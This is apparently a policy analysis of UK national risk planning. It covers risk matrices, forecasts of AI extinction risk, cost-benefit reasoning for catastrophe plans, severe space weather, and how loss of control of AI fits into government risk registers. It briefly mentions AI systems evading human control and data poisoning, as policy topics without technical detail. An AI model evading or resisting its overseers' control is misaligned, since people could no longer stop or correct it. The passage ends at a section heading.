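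Intelligence agencies can assess the groups they know about. In 2019, British officials included an attack only if there was credible evidence that potential perpetrators had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that Britain was vulnerable. An attack by a capable group that had escaped notice would fail that test. A laboratory accident would also fail because it involves no hostile intent, although officials could assess it as a non-malicious risk. Estimates for the most destructive versions of these events have to rely mostly on expert judgement.

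#### Artificial intelligence

For an existential catastrophe caused by AI, there is no historical frequency and no agreed model from which to calculate a probability. Intelligence agencies can assess who might misuse an AI system, but this doesn't cover cases where people could lose control of one without anybody intending harm. The remaining methods are elicitation and forecasting panels. Organisers can test panel members on shorter-term questions about AI, such as when a system will pass a particular exam, but not on extinction.

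### What happened when experts and forecasters tried

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other subjects.

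Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. They later joined mixed teams and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for giving persuasive reasons.

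The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

Despite that disagreement, both estimates would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact on the British scale. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' estimate comes to just under 0.2% over five years and the superforecasters' to about 0.02%. Both would also have met the 2019 limit, because they are above 1 in 100,000 a year. For a population of 67 million, the experts' estimate gives about 130,000 expected deaths over five years, and the superforecasters' gives about 16,000.

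These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since participants made them before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the shorter-term predictions can now be checked. The median superforecaster predicted that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the median expert predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

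The Institute has since found signs of the same mistake in newer forecasts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

Forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would progress. That doesn't necessarily mean they have underestimated the risk of extinction, because a forecaster could expect much faster progress and still think that people will keep control of the systems. But officials who use a panel's low estimate of that risk to justify not acting on AI should know about this record.

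Hilton advised relying less on likelihood estimates for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Private companies increasingly ask how large a risk is and how vulnerable they are to it, and they warn against putting much weight on a speculative probability. Hilton also suggested running exercises in which people try to defeat a plan, and scoring the quality of the evidence behind each probability. A government review had recommended such scores in 2012.

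The government now rates its confidence in its estimates of likelihood and impact, and draws lines around each risk's position to show the uncertainty. These lines appear with the individual entries, while the main matrix gives each risk a single position. The Lords committee found that uncertainty about likelihood could span at least a factor of ten, enough to cover two or three bands.

### Whether the matrix steers attention

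Defenders of the matrix can say that it only starts a discussion. Officials describe it as a way to compare risks and inform planning, and Vallance cautioned decision-makers against judging how much attention a risk deserves directly from its place on the matrix. Lord Ricketts told the Lords committee that the 2020 register wasn't much of a guide to prioritising resources. If ministers decide on other grounds, a crude matrix may do little harm.

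There is good evidence that officials have also used the risk matrix to guide planning. In guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, they divided the matrix into colours to assess whether a risk was likely to need specific planning. Red risks were likely to need specific plans, while officials could plan for the consequences of other risks more generically. Before deciding whether to add a new risk, they also considered where it would probably fall on the matrix and what that would mean for planning.

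Ministers have also used likelihood and impact to set priorities. The UK government's earlier *National Security Risk Assessment* gave the most weight to risks that were more likely and would do more damage, then sorted the most important ones into three tiers, according to a factsheet on the assessment. In the foreword to the Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment*, the government wrote that risk assessment "underpins everything we do". The current guide encourages businesses and emergency planners to use the scores to set their own priorities.

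In *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, named water infrastructure failure and a pandemic as the most severe risks facing the UK, noting that both combine potentially catastrophic impact with high likelihood. A hazard with a likelihood score of 1 wouldn't meet that standard, even if its impact were as great or greater.

Officials knew that a risk's score depended on how they defined its reasonable worst-case scenario. In *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, a letter to one of the government's chief scientific advisers, Katharine Hammond (2019) agreed that these definitions and their effect on scoring should be a priority. Some civil servants also told Hilton that decision-makers wouldn't engage unless officials could be very clear about a concrete, imminent risk. A low likelihood score makes it harder to get decision-makers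 to engage.

The defence is therefore reasonable for familiar hazards, where a wrong score may move a risk by one box on the matrix and planners know the subject well enough to notice. It is much weaker for events without precedent, because planners have little other knowledge to correct the score with. The Lords committee questioned how anyone could meaningfully use the matrix to set priorities when likelihood was so uncertain.

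Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, offered the committee an alternative that groups hazards by how governments should manage them. He uses nine indicators, including how uncertain the estimates are and whether the damage is reversible. His classes include "Cyclops", for severe hazards whose likelihood is very uncertain, and "Pandora's box", for hazards whose likelihood and impact are uncertain and whose damage would be lasting, widespread and irreversible. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of this system.

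British officials made some allowance for the problem in the guidance that the Inquiry published. On their diagram of the matrix, they marked an area for significant but less likely risks. For those risks, officials couldn't rely on colour alone and had to make an "evidence based judgement" about whether to plan specifically or generically.

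## Choosing between a specific plan, a general capability and no plan

British officials have to judge whether a serious but unlikely risk needs its own plan. That depends mostly on whether the risk requires anything that other emergencies don't, and on how much a plan would achieve for its cost.

### The case for each choice

A specific plan makes most sense for a hazard that requires unusual equipment or expertise. After a release of radioactive material, responders need instruments that measure doses and staff who can interpret the readings. They can't improvise either in the first few hours, and a flood plan won't provide them. The main drawback of a specific plan is that it may be of little use if the hazard takes an unexpected form, as Britain found when it faced a coronavirus after preparing for influenza.

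General capability suits hazards with similar consequences. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster response in the United States, plans this way. FEMA (2020) explained that planning separately for every threat and hazard would take enormous time and resources. Money spent on general capability is also less likely to be wasted, because some emergency will probably need it. However, governments tend to size this capability for familiar emergencies, so it may be far too small for a catastrophe.

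Having no plan saves money and attention, and is reasonable when the probability is tiny or when nobody knows of anything useful to do. For example, a government gains nothing from a response plan for a nearby exploding star. But a useful response may be found later, so a department might still pay for research.

Departments can also combine a general capability with a specific plan. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, says in *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026) that departments should check whether their generic plans would work in a severe solar storm, fill any gaps with specific planning, and share the result with the lead department. Officials therefore often have to decide how much specific planning to add to the general capability.

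### When a specific plan pays for itself

Suppose a specific plan costs £20 million a year to maintain, and the catastrophe it covers would cost the country £500 billion. If the plan would cut that loss by 10%, it would save £50 billion when the catastrophe happened. Multiplying £50 billion by the chance of the catastrophe each year gives the plan's average yearly benefit:

| Annual chance of the catastrophe | Average yearly benefit | Benefit minus the £20 million cost |
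|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £5 million | −£15 million |
| 1 in 2,500 | £20 million | £0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £50 million | £30 million |

The plan pays for itself if the annual chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 2,500 or higher. Over five years that is about 0.2%, the boundary between likelihood scores of 1 and 2 on the British scale. With these figures, an official could reasonably refuse to make a plan for any hazard that scored 1.

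That rule fails if the loss is larger. For a £5 trillion catastrophe, the same plan would be worth its cost at an annual probability of 1 in 25,000 or higher, and many hazards with a likelihood score of 1 would meet that threshold. The highest impact band has no upper limit, so the official can't tell from the two scores alone whether a plan is worthwhile.

The plan's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of the catastrophe, so a department that overestimated one would make as large a mistake as if it had overestimated the other by the same factor. If the plan cut the £500 billion loss by only 1%, it would be worth its cost only if the catastrophe had at least a 1 in 250 chance of happening each year.

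### What the calculation leaves out

The example includes only money. Suppose the catastrophe would also kill a million people and the plan would save 10% of them. If the government valued each death prevented at £2 million, those 100,000 lives would add £200 billion to the benefit. The plan would then be worth its cost if the catastrophe had at least a 1 in 12,500 chance of happening each year. That includes 1 in 10,000, where the plan previously lost £15 million a year. Deaths can easily matter more than economic damage. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an economics paper, points out that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5% chance of dying than to avoid a 5% drop in consumption.

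The calculation also ignores future generations. If a catastrophe ended humanity, the people who might have lived afterwards would never exist. People disagree about whether this is a loss, but anyone who gives it much weight would consider the plan worthwhile even if the catastrophe were far less likely.

Discounting means counting a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. It makes no difference in the example because the department pays each year for that year's protection, but it matters a great deal when a department has to pay in advance. At a discount rate of 3% a year, avoiding a £50 billion loss 50 years from now is worth about £11 billion today, compared with £1.7 billion at 7%.

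The probability itself may also be uncertain. Suppose half of a department's experts put the annual chance at 1 in 1,000, the other half put it at 1 in 100,000, and the official has no reason to trust one group more. The official should then use the average of the two probabilities, about 1 in 2,000, which is high enough to accept the original plan. The geometric mean, 1 in 10,000, would lead the official to reject it, even though the plan would be worth £50 million a year if the more worried experts were right and would lose at most £20 million if they were wrong. Uncertainty can therefore strengthen the case for a cheap plan. But averaging also gives a lot of influence to whoever makes the highest estimate, so the official needs good reasons for taking that estimate seriously.

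A plan may also have benefits beyond the hazard it was written for. If half of the £20 million went on equipment that the country needed anyway, the extra cost would be £10 million, and the plan would be worth that cost at a probability of 1 in 5,000 or higher. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends exploring several scenarios partly because this helps with "least-regrets" planning, which favours measures that would be useful however events turned out.

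### Planning for consequences instead of causes

British officials have used figures called the National Resilience Planning Assumptions to decide how much general capability to build. According to the House of Lords committee's 2021 report, officials identified the consequences that risks in the National Security Risk Assessment had in common and the greatest plausible scale, duration and magnitude of each, then wrote generic plans for those consequences. For example, if a chemical leak would force 5,000 people from their homes, a flood 20,000 and a dam failure 50,000, planners could prepare to shelter 50,000 people without knowing which would happen.

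These assumptions are only as severe as the scenarios they are based on. If officials have discounted the worst versions of every hazard, a generic plan won't cover those versions either.

The Lords committee wanted the government to rely much more on general capability. It argued that officials should stop forecasting and mitigating individual risks and build what it called generalised resilience, because risks were becoming harder to predict. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for the Cabinet Office, told the committee that Britain was weakest at flexible responses that didn't depend on correctly guessing what would happen. Tim Watson, a cyber security professor, thought that listing specific hazards was useful but that optimising for them often damaged general resilience.

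The statistician David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman suggested to the committee that officials start from the knock-on effects of disasters, since these are often very similar across different disasters, and work backwards. Some of those effects reach much further than the original damage. Jim Hall, an Oxford professor who studies infrastructure, told the committee that 15% of homes were at risk of flooding but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. In tests of the electricity system, 40% of the failures his team examined spread to other infrastructure. A plan that covered only flooded homes or only power stations would miss most of these knock-on effects.

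The committee's argument is persuasive for surprises that society can absorb. A country with spare hospital beds, food stocks and backup communications would have coped better with Covid-19 whether or not it had predicted a coronavirus. But spare capacity is expensive. In a January 2023 debate on the committee's report, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, a committee member said that resilience automatically implies redundancy and that some of the spending would never be used.

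General capability also can't supply equipment or knowledge that only one hazard requires. The committee said resilience offers the best defence against severe space weather, yet space weather is one of the rare hazards for which the government has done a lot of specific planning.

### Severe space weather

Space weather comes mainly from the Sun. Large solar eruptions can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which sends extra currents through long wires and can overheat the transformers in an electricity network. The largest storm on record, the Carrington event of September 1859, disrupted telegraphs. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, assesses the risk for the government, and its reasonable worst-case scenario is a storm about as large as the Carrington event.

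Such a storm could disrupt air travel for several weeks and make satellite navigation unreliable. Some areas might lose power for up to a day if the electricity system shut itself down, or for months if transformers failed. In 2022 the Met Office estimated the cost to Britain at about £9 billion, though the National Audit Office considers this figure uncertain.

The UK government's *Space weather preparedness strategy* (2015) updated a 2014 strategy and covered electricity, transport, satellite navigation, telecommunications and government. GPS World, a trade magazine, described its approach as designing protection into infrastructure, issuing warnings and preparing to respond. The *UK Severe Space Weather Preparedness Strategy*, which replaced the 2015 strategy in September 2021, contains 12 broad commitments.

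Britain also has capabilities for solar storms that would be useless against most other hazards. The Met Office has run a round-the-clock space weather centre since 2014, at a cost of about £6.7 million in 2025–26. Since 2003, National Grid has required new transformers to withstand the currents solar storms cause. *UK strengthens defenses against severe solar storms*, by the public research funder UK Research and Innovation, describes a programme of 11 projects that moved new models and data into live forecasting.

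Several features of the hazard help explain this effort. The government put the chance of a severe event at 5–25% over five years, so it is rare but not extremely unlikely. Such an event has happened before, and smaller storms have also done damage, including one in March 1989 that left six million people in Canada without power for nine hours. Specialists also know how to respond. Forecasters can warn of a geomagnetic storm between 18 hours and four days ahead, and engineers can shut down vulnerable transformers to prevent damage. But forecasters can judge a storm's intensity accurately only about half an hour before it arrives, so people need to agree in advance who will do what.

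The space weather centre also looks like good value. A 5% chance over five years of a storm costing £9 billion is about 1% a year, which makes the average loss roughly £90 million a year. At that probability, the centre would pay for itself if its warnings cut the loss by about 7%. The case for Vigil, a European satellite to which Britain has committed about £300 million, is less clear on this measure. Vigil should operate for five years, during which the average British loss would be between £450 million and £2.25 billion, so it would have to prevent between 13% and two-thirds of the loss to cover Britain's contribution. It may also bring scientific and industrial benefits.

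A strategy for a hazard doesn't guarantee that every department has a plan for it. In 2023 and 2024, the energy department asked other departments for their plans and received limited replies. The electricity and aviation sectors had the most developed plans. Departments responsible for other sectors told the National Audit Office that they had competing priorities, too few resources or no way of engaging with their sector. By the time of the report, officials had run three discussion exercises but no full simulation with local responders. The 2021 strategy had no target for how resilient the country should become, so nobody could say how much more planning was needed.

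Even this specific planning is for the reasonable worst case. According to UKHSA's *What is space weather and why are we monitoring it?* (2025), storms that occur about once in a thousand years could be much worse than the Carrington event. Planning for space weather is good evidence that a government will plan for a hazard few people think about, but weaker evidence that it will plan for one that has never happened or that it considers very improbable.

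### When recovery may be impossible

General resilience includes the ability to recover, which usually depends on people and places that the disaster has spared. Crews come from the next county after a flood, and other countries send food and money after an earthquake. If a catastrophe struck every country at once, there might be nobody to send help, and recovery would be impossible after human extinction.

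*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) describes ruin as an absorbing barrier, a point of no return. On this view, destroying a whole system is far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because after the smaller loss the surviving nine-tenths could rebuild. An official who plans only for larger versions of ordinary emergencies would miss that difference.

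For existential risks, most of the useful work has to happen before the damage becomes irreversible. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give a hypothetical example in which an engineered disease has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research that halved the chance of an outbreak would reduce the overall risk to 0.5%, and early detection that halved the chance of an outbreak becoming an existential catastrophe would do the same. Doing both would reduce it to 0.25%.

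Some general capabilities would still help. Food reserves might stop a famine from causing civilisation to collapse, and people in well-equipped refuges might survive to rebuild. But much of the prevention would consist of laboratory rules, treaties and research, which emergency planners don't normally control. Even if a department has no use for a response plan, it could be wrong to do nothing. It should consider prevention separately, because the usual choice between a specific plan and general capability is mostly about response.

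### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Many arguments for preventing existential catastrophe depend on the value of future generations. But in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to the United States and conclude that it should spend much more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all.

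Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics over the next century with his 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which gives about a 17% chance of such a catastrophe. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85% a decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so the catastrophe would kill more than half of them, and each American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

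They then consider a package of preventive measures, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, steps to reduce nuclear risk and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life saved, the US Department of Transportation's lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade and every cost at the start, and still get $646 billion. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits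 would be more than 20 times the costs.

The argument depends on the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley admit they don't fully defend. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This may be true, but it is a judgement. On their most cautious assumptions, the package would stop paying for itself if the reduction were below about 0.06 points.

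Their risk estimates could also be too high. If the true risk were a tenth as large and the package removed the same share of it, the cautious estimate of the benefit would fall to about $65 billion, well below the cost. The most favourable estimate would fall to about $800 billion, still twice the cost. The benefit can therefore exceed the cost even if the risk estimates are much too high, but only if the measures work fairly well.

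Shulman and Thornley's reply on pandemics doesn't require any estimate of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of another pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. This is probably their most convincing argument for a sceptical finance ministry, because it holds even if such a pandemic happens only once a century.

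*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about particle accelerators, objects to this way of valuing lives. It criticises the judge Richard Posner for valuing human extinction at $600 trillion by scaling up $50,000 per person. The amount people would accept for a small risk to themselves doesn't include what they would pay to save their families or their country, so adding up the individual amounts may not measure the loss of everyone. But including those amounts would raise the total and strengthen the case for prevention. Posner also suspected that people would demand nothing for bearing a minuscule risk. This is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley's package, which would reduce each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 over the decade, a larger reduction than the 1 in 10,000 that researchers often ask people to value.

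The American result doesn't apply directly to Britain, which has about a fifth as many people. On the cautious assumptions, the same 0.1-point reduction would be worth only about $130 billion to Britain, so a British government that paid the whole $400 billion would spend more than the reduction was worth. It would need to choose the cheapest measures or share the cost with other countries. Shulman and Thornley recommend such cooperation because everyone benefits from a lower global risk.

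They also argue against asking governments to give future generations overwhelming weight, because this would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject it. They propose that governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, plus whatever extra citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year, this would raise $1.65 billion annually for projects such as refuges.

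### The case against planning for every unlikely catastrophe

Officials can write, update and practise only a limited number of plans, so they can't have one for every unlikely disaster someone could describe. David Blagden, a security researcher, suggested to the Lords committee that risk lists keep growing because governments don't want to be proven wrong. Letwin warned the committee that trying to be comprehensive was unlikely to be productive. Brooke Rogers, a behavioural scientist, said that emergency planning was often only one part of an official's job. Writing an extra plan for a remote catastrophe may therefore delay an exercise for a flood that will probably happen.

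Paying to avert several catastrophes can also be unwise, even when averting each one alone would be worthwhile. *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) gives an example with five potential catastrophes, where it may be best to avert only three even though the benefit of averting each exceeds the cost. The paper measures the cost as a permanent tax on consumption, so people have less left after paying for a few projects, and each further sacrifice hurts more. A £20 million plan is too small to have this effect on a country, but a department with a fixed number of planners faces a similar problem.

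A deeper objection is that tiny probabilities can be used to justify almost any spending. At an annual chance of 1 in a billion, the £20 million plan would need to prevent a loss of £20 quadrillion to be worth its cost, and no economy is that large. But at £2 million a life, 10 billion future lives would be worth that much, and it is easy to imagine a future with far more people. Anyone who wanted money for a project could therefore invent a scenario in which it saved enough future lives to justify the cost.

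*The Precautionary Principle* takes this reasoning to its limit by treating permanent ruin as an infinite harm, which no finite gain can outweigh at any probability above zero. This rule may work for deciding whether to permit a dangerous activity, because a government can refuse. It doesn't help an official divide a fixed budget among risks, since a 1 in 100 chance of ruin and a 1 in a trillion chance would both have infinite expected harm.

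*Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a philosophy paper, argues that a long shot with an enormous payoff can stochastically dominate a safe choice when people are already very uncertain about how much value the universe contains. This means the long shot is at least as likely to reach every possible standard of success and more likely to reach some of them. The paper also offers a possible limit, because the long shot no longer dominates if its probability is below some threshold, which the paper puts at probably no more than 1 in a billion.

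The threshold depends on disputed assumptions, and it applies to the chance that the plan makes a difference, which is lower than the chance of the catastrophe. Even so, Britain's 2019 entry limit of 1 in 100,000 was at least 10,000 times higher than the threshold. To defend a limit that high, officials will have to cite scarce staff and poor evidence, because this argument only justifies ignoring far smaller probabilities.

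The objection is therefore strongest against scenarios that are largely speculative. It is much weaker when a proposal has independent evidence of how the catastrophe could happen, a known measure that would reduce the risk, and a benefit to people alive today that covers the cost. A department could require all three before spending much on a plan, and many proposals to reduce pandemic risk would meet that standard.

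### Political incentives and Treasury rules

A worthwhile plan may still get no money. A hazard with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance has about a 0.5% chance of happening during a five-year parliament, so a minister who pays for the plan will almost certainly see no benefit from it in that time. Spiegelhalter and Freeman told the Lords committee that governments may also fear that the public will see such preparation as a waste. Voters have little reason to press for it either because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, a person who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and receives a tiny share of the benefit.

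Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee, said in the 2023 debate that a minister who asks the Chancellor to take money from schools and hospitals for something that may not happen for 20 years is likely to get "a dusty answer". Letwin doubted that a dedicated resilience minister would do better, because the Treasury would underfund that minister for the same reasons. The committee proposed an independent office instead.

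Witnesses also blamed Treasury rules. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, requires officials to discount future costs and benefits. The House of Lords committee concluded in 2021 that the Green Book's discount rates favoured short-term gains and discouraged spending on risk. Letwin said the method didn't suit decisions that resemble buying insurance.

Discounting can explain only part of the neglect, because it counts heavily against a flood barrier or a refuge that may not prove useful for 50 years but hardly affects a plan that costs £20 million and protects the country in the same year. The greater obstacle to plans like that is probably that departments put serious money into what is happening now and little into what might happen, a habit that Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser, described to the committee.

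The committee cited research that found the benefits of reducing disaster risk averaged about four times the costs. This finding is a good reason to spend more on familiar hazards. It is less informative about unprecedented ones, because researchers can measure the benefits only for disasters that happen often enough to study.

The Treasury process changed somewhat in the 2025 Spending Review, when the Cabinet Office first asked departments which of their bids would improve resilience to risks in the NSRA and advised the Treasury on which to favour. Five packages relied heavily on severe space weather as justification, and the science department told the National Audit Office that it had since received approval for the funding. But lead departments still get no automatic funding when they take on a risk. The review also compared the bids departments had chosen to make without assessing what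 the country needed for space weather as a whole, so planning for a catastrophe would have gained nothing from the new process if no department had bid for it.

### Matching the method to the risk

Governments can use Ortwin Renn's risk classes to make the choice without relying on a single likelihood score. The Lords committee described four classes besides Cyclops and Pandora's box. Renn's system doesn't include a rule for when to write a specific plan, so the last column below is an inference from the features of each class.

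| Class | Main features | Example | A reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles' sword | High impact, low probability | Nuclear power stations | Specific plan, with strong prevention |
| Cyclops | High impact, very uncertain likelihood | Earthquakes | General capability, plus a specific plan for unusual needs |
| Pythia | Highly uncertain impact and likelihood | Human interventions in ecosystems | Research and flexible capability |
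| Pandora's box | Uncertain impact and likelihood; lasting, widespread, irreversible damage | Organic pollutants | Prevention before the evidence is complete |
| Cassandra | High impact and likelihood, but delayed damage | Climate change | Long-term policy to reduce the risk |
| Medusa | Low impact and probability, but high public concern | Mobile phone radiation | Public information, with no emergency plan |

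Severe space weather best fits Renn's Cyclops class, and Britain's mix of general capability and specific planning suits it reasonably well. An engineered pandemic that threatened humanity's survival would be closer to the Pandora's box class. The pandemic could look less urgent than the storm on the British matrix, but under Renn's system officials should consider prevention first because the damage would be irreversible.

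Using the classes still requires judgement, because experts could disagree about whether a hazard's likelihood is low or uncertain, and so whether it belongs with Damocles or Cyclops. The classes also don't indicate how much to spend, so an official would still need something like the break-even calculation. But a department using them would have to ask whether the country could recover, and if the answer was no, it would find it hard to justify relying on general capability alone.

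## Deciding where AI belongs in a risk register

Britain's national risk documents have included artificial intelligence since at least 2023, but without the planning scenario, score and lead department that severe space weather has. Officials class it as a chronic risk and ask departments to consider how it could worsen the emergencies they already plan for. It is less clear what to do about loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can't stop or correct it when it acts against their wishes.

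### AI in British risk documents since 2023

Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, wrote in the foreword to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* that technologies such as AI brought opportunities but also "a number of risks". None of the register's risk summaries had AI in its title, and officials instead named AI as a chronic risk. Telecoms Tech News reported that AI could erode the economy, community, way of life and national security, but that wording comes from the government's general definition of a chronic risk, so it gives little information about AI in particular. Arun Kumar, a regional director at the software company ManageEngine, told the website that the register needed to keep pace with cyber attacks and prepare for AI to become "an agent of chaos".

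The UK Government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 has four pages on AI, mostly about frontier AI, the most capable models that can do a wide range of tasks. The harms it lists include biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse images and lost jobs. It also covers data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful material to the data a model learns from.

The most extreme outcomes in the entry come from people using AI against each other. In a diagram of connections with other risks, officials noted that frontier AI may help people design biological weapons and carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. Under longer-term uncertainties, they suggested that countries may enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse. They accepted that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but they didn't describe anyone losing control of a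 system or mention human extinction. It's unclear whether they considered and rejected these outcomes.

The analysis also includes instructions for organisations running their own workshops on chronic risks. Officials recommend looking 20 years ahead and beyond, and say participants should not rule anything out as too improbable at the start. But they also warn against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will most likely be a mixture of good and bad. Although that warning is sensible for most of the 26 risks, it could lead a group to drop loss of control of AI for sounding too dystopian before asking whether it is plausible.

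Officials describe the analysis as a snapshot and plan to publish another before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. That seems a long wait for AI. According to a 2023 review cited in the AI entry, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow 8 to 16 times in a year.

The government again referred to AI as a chronic risk in the 2025 register, and it kept this classification in July 2026. In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK Government names seven new risks:

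- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure, which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

Press reports also mention a cyber attack on police systems, which officials may have counted under criminal justice.

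One of the new cyber entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is a sophisticated attack on one or more data centres, after which restoring the lost information could take years. Another is a malware attack that leaves a water company unable to see or control its own systems, with recovery taking several months. Officials gave both a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact. Defence Online (2026) connected the update to AI, which it said was making cyber attacks more sophisticated and widespread. But officials defined these entries by their targets, and either attack could happen without AI.

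None of the seven additions covers loss of control. An MP asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include it, so the published register almost certainly has no entry for it. The classified NSRA could have one.

### What ministers said in 2026

The MP submitted the question on 20 February, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered five days later. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Jarvis did not commit the government either way. He said officials kept all the risks in the register under review so that it contained the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparedness, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis already covered AI. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had its own AI risk register, which "includes AI-loss-of control scenarios".

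This is the most informative public statement on the subject, because it means someone in government has written at least one such scenario. Jarvis didn't describe the scenarios, give their scores or say who would respond if one happened. A department can list a risk in its own register without any other department preparing for it.

A second question that day was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparedness across government for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a DSIT minister, replied on 5 March that many experts took the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. He said the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was researching capabilities that could help AI evade human control. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them.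 Neither research programme would decide which department does what in an emergency, and Narayan named no body that would. One may still exist, but he had an obvious reason to mention it because he had been asked directly.

In another answer the same day, also on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government was preparing for emerging AI risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts". The government therefore doesn't dismiss the more dramatic forecasts.

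Ministers described AI differently when they presented the 2026 register. In the annual resilience statement of 14 July (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2026), the Cabinet Office said AI brought threats "if it is weaponised by criminals against us", and gave new kinds of cyber attack as its example. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) reports that a resilience paper published that day similarly said frontier AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks, and that the government will publish a National Cyber Action Plan in response.

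DSIT studies loss of control, but the Cabinet Office runs the national system for emergencies. DSIT ministers discuss AI systems that might evade human control, while the Cabinet Office mostly discusses criminals and hostile states. When an MP asked the Cabinet Office about loss of control, its minister referred to DSIT's work. This division of labour could be sensible, but it requires someone to pass DSIT's scenarios to the people who would have to respond, and neither minister said that anyone does.

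### What follows from each label

The choice between "acute" and "chronic" determines what officials have to write down.

| | Acute entry | Chronic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A reasonable worst case | Several possible developments, short-term and longer-term |
| Scores | Likelihood and impact, each out of 5 | None |
| Responsibility | A lead department | No single owner in the AI entry |
| Preparation | Capabilities needed for response and recovery | Example measures, which may not be current policy |
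| Effect on other risks | Occasional linked scenarios | Owners of acute risks must show how it affects them |

The telecommunications entry in the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* shows how the acute label helps people hold ministers to account. The scenario is a disruptive attack on a major network provider that affects millions of customers. DSIT, the lead department, introduced the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 to make providers build and run secure networks. A journalist or MP who thought this was inadequate would know which minister to ask and which event the minister should be ready for.

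The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis lists AISI, a health service AI laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that works on cyber resilience, as example measures. All three may be useful, but none is an emergency responder.

The chronic label has one practical effect, which is that owners of acute risks have to account for AI at every update. This effect could be large, because if departments do this properly, dozens of them will think about AI without anyone having to write a separate AI plan. However, the duty applies only to risks that already have an owner, so no department has to look for emergencies that AI could cause but that aren't in the register.

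Loss of control could be a chronic or an acute risk. A government might gradually hand so many decisions to AI systems that nobody could take them back, which would be a chronic problem with no single event to respond to. A system that suddenly started disabling hospital computers would be an acute one. Classing AI as a chronic risk is reasonable, but it leaves open how to treat a sudden loss of control. Officials already class climate change as a chronic risk while listing heatwaves and floods as acute ones.

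### A cause, a weapon or an event of its own

Officials could treat AI as something that worsens risks already on the register, give AI misuse its own entry, or give loss of control over AI its own entry. They could do all three, but so far the government has publicly adopted only the first.

#### AI as a cause that worsens other risks

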